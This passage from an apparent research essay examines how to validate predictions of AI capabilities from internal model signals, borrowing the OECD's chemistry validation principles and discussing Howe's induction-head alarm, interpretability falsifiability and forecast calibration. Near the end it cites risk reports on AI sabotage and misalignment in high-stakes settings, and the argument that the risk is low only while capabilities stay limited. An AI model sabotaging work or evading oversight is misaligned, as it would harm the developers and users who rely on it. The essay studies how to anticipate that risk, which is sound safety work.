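| Defined domain | No rule for rejecting unfamiliar models | Partly: limits stated, but no test for whether a new run is inside them |
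| Separate test of predictivity | Partly: random halves with relatives on both sides | Yes: new seeds and new settings |
| Mechanism considered | Partly: a general theory of spectra | Yes: a known circuit, with a test designed to defeat the rule |
| Whole families held out | No | Partly: a new width, language and learning rate, but only small models |
| Simple baselines | No: only two methods that use activations | Yes: training loss and early signs of copying |
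| Scrambled outcomes | No | No, although later tests used rules fixed in advance |
| Blocked runs | Does not apply | Yes: no false alarms in 33 runs with the right alarm |
| Lead time with correlation | Does not apply | Yes |
| Intervals with measured coverage | No | Yes: 39 of 40 events covered |
| Rules frozen before the data | Not reported | Yes, but in Howe's own repository |

Zhang and colleagues could fill most of the gaps in their study without training any models, because they already have the spectral tables and the scores. They could hold out one model family at a time, add parameter count as a baseline and shuffle the scores. Their stated aim is to organize large collections of public models. Under the OECD's approach, predicting the scores of a new family would be a different purpose and need its own assessment.

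A data set contract would also have cleared up some confusion about how the paper's method was tested. The paper describes its setup as five-fold cross-validation, but the results come from 100 random splits into halves. For EmbedLLM, one of the competing methods, it describes leave-one-out testing, which would let EmbedLLM learn from 498 models, while the paper's own method learned from 249. If the published errors come from these different tests, the comparison favours EmbedLLM.

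Howe's study meets more of the requirements but is much narrower, covering only one ability in small transformers. Two of the tests on new settings had only three blocked runs each, although Howe's protocol requires at least five in each part of a data set. The original 30 runs also barely varied enough for the test. Howe had required the slowest run to take at least 1.3 times as long as the fastest to acquire induction, and the actual ratio was 1.31.

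### Should a predictor need a mechanism?

The OECD does not reject models without a known mechanism. In its notes, it acknowledges that an explanation isn't always possible and that one model may have several. It asks only that developers consider how the descriptors might be connected to the endpoint and document what they find. According to the OECD guidance, a useful model may lack an explanation because it is at an early stage of development.

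Finding an explanation after fitting a model is often fairly easy. In 1977, Hansch and colleagues fitted an equation to 25 compounds that bind to papain, an enzyme. Substituents that draw electrons away from the rest of the molecule improved binding, which made sense because the binding site contains an electron-rich sulphur group. This was plausible, but the opposite effect might have prompted a different explanation. It therefore helps to know whether an explanation came before or after the results, and under the 2023 framework, developers should say which.

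The best argument for requiring a mechanism is that it can indicate when a predictor will fail. Howe concludes from the failures in the grokking experiments that knowledge of the mechanism transfers to new settings better than fitted numbers do.

But researchers can be wrong about mechanisms. Howe, for example, wrongly expected previous-token heads to form in models trained on text without repetition. A convincing explanation could therefore lead a developer to trust a predictor outside its tested range without good reason.

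*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better standard, under which explanations of a network's behaviour must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One example is a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. If a neuron responds to male doctors and helps the model choose masculine words, the training text can't show whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". Researchers can test the two explanations on a sentence about a female doctor, for which they make different predictions.

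Lee and colleagues rate four common families of interpretability methods and find that none fully meets all three criteria. Attention-based explanations meet none of them. *Probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, are reproducible, but are rated only "maybe" on the other two criteria. These ratings are judgements in a position paper, not measurements, and Howe's work suggests that the attention rating is too sweeping. Howe used the previous-token score, an attention measure, to make forecasts that could have failed, and in one language they did. The forecasts could be tested because Howe stated in advance what the score should predict.

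A reasonable standard for capability predictions would therefore require that any explanation offered face a test that could prove it wrong, but would not require an explanation in every case. A predictor without an explanation would still be usable for the families and recipes researchers have tested it on. Wider use would require new tests or a mechanism that had survived attempts to disprove it.

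Chemistry also shows how a track record can partly make up for missing documentation. ECOSAR, which the US Environmental Protection Agency uses, has separate models for more than 100 classes of chemicals, some of them fitted to confidential data. According to the OECD guidance, 96 of its 123 models fell short of the validation principles, yet the system as a whole made accurate and useful predictions. This suggests that regulators can learn a lot by regularly comparing a system's past predictions with the results. Mechanisms may still matter, because ECOSAR relies on expert knowledge about classes of chemicals.

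### Decisions that could rest on a forecast

*The Characterisation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships* (2005), guidance from the European Commission, describes using QSAR predictions either to replace experimental data or to supplement it as one piece of evidence among several. Current predictions of capabilities from internal structure are suitable only as supplementary evidence. A developer could use them to choose which checkpoints to test first or to decide when to prepare a difficult evaluation. Mistakes in these decisions do fairly little harm, and the OECD framework likewise allows lower reliability for screening a large database.

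Developers need forecasts because some obligations in their safety policies begin when a model reaches a certain level of capability. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had so far applied mainly to serious misuse by humans, but it also included commitments about models that might cause harm through their own behaviour. Those commitments would take effect once a future model passed a capability threshold, and a forecast could give the company time to prepare safeguards before then.

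The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The code doesn't require any particular forecasting method, so an internal descriptor could contribute to the estimate if it had passed suitable tests.

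Forecasts could also help a developer decide how long a safety assessment remains valid. METR, which evaluates AI systems and developers' claims about their risks, notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic applied its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models "within a specified scope of applicability". This scope is much like an applicability domain in chemistry. If a forecast suggested that the next model would have new abilities relevant to sabotage, the developer would have reason to repeat the assessment.

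Anthropic published a longer risk report in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists its three subjects as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. METR assessed the first in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That argument holds only while capabilities stay limited, so a developer whose capability forecast was too low could keep relying on the argument after it had stopped being true.

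A false alarm usually leads to some extra testing, while a missed ability could leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. A developer can therefore reasonably run a test earlier because of a forecast with a modest record, but would need far stronger evidence to postpone or skip one. Howe's alarm comes closest to meeting this standard for induction, but no comparable evidence exists for a dangerous ability in a leading model.

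### One run and no controls

The developer of a leading model can't meet many of these requirements, because it normally has only one training run and no controls. Small academic experiments can follow a strict protocol, but their results may not apply to leading models.

Howe acknowledges this gap and suggests that developers build a library of blocked runs, including some in which the precursor is useful for something else, since these exposed the weakness of Howe's first alarm. Because of the cost, most of the runs would have to use smaller models. The library could show that an alarm is unreliable, but an alarm that worked on every small model might still fail on a large one.

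One training run can test many forecasts. Before training each new model, a developer could forecast dozens of its abilities, give each forecast a 90% interval, and deposit the forecasts with an outside evaluator. After several models, the developer would have a substantial record. If only 70 of 100 intervals contained the true result, it would know that its intervals were too narrow. This resembles the regular reviews of ECOSAR, and it doesn't require anyone to train the same leading model twice.

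The record would be less informative than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts about one model tend to fail together. Suppose a developer makes 20 forecasts for each of five models, and the correlation between errors on the same model is 0.3. The 100 forecasts then provide about as much information as

100 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 15

independent ones. That is enough to expose serious overconfidence but not to confirm 90% coverage.

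Howe also recommends retesting a monitor after any change to the recipe that could alter the pace of training. Developers of leading models make such changes with almost every generation, so they could rarely rely on a fixed calibration. Their records would let them judge how well their forecasting methods work on new recipes, which they would need to know before relying on a forecast for the next model.
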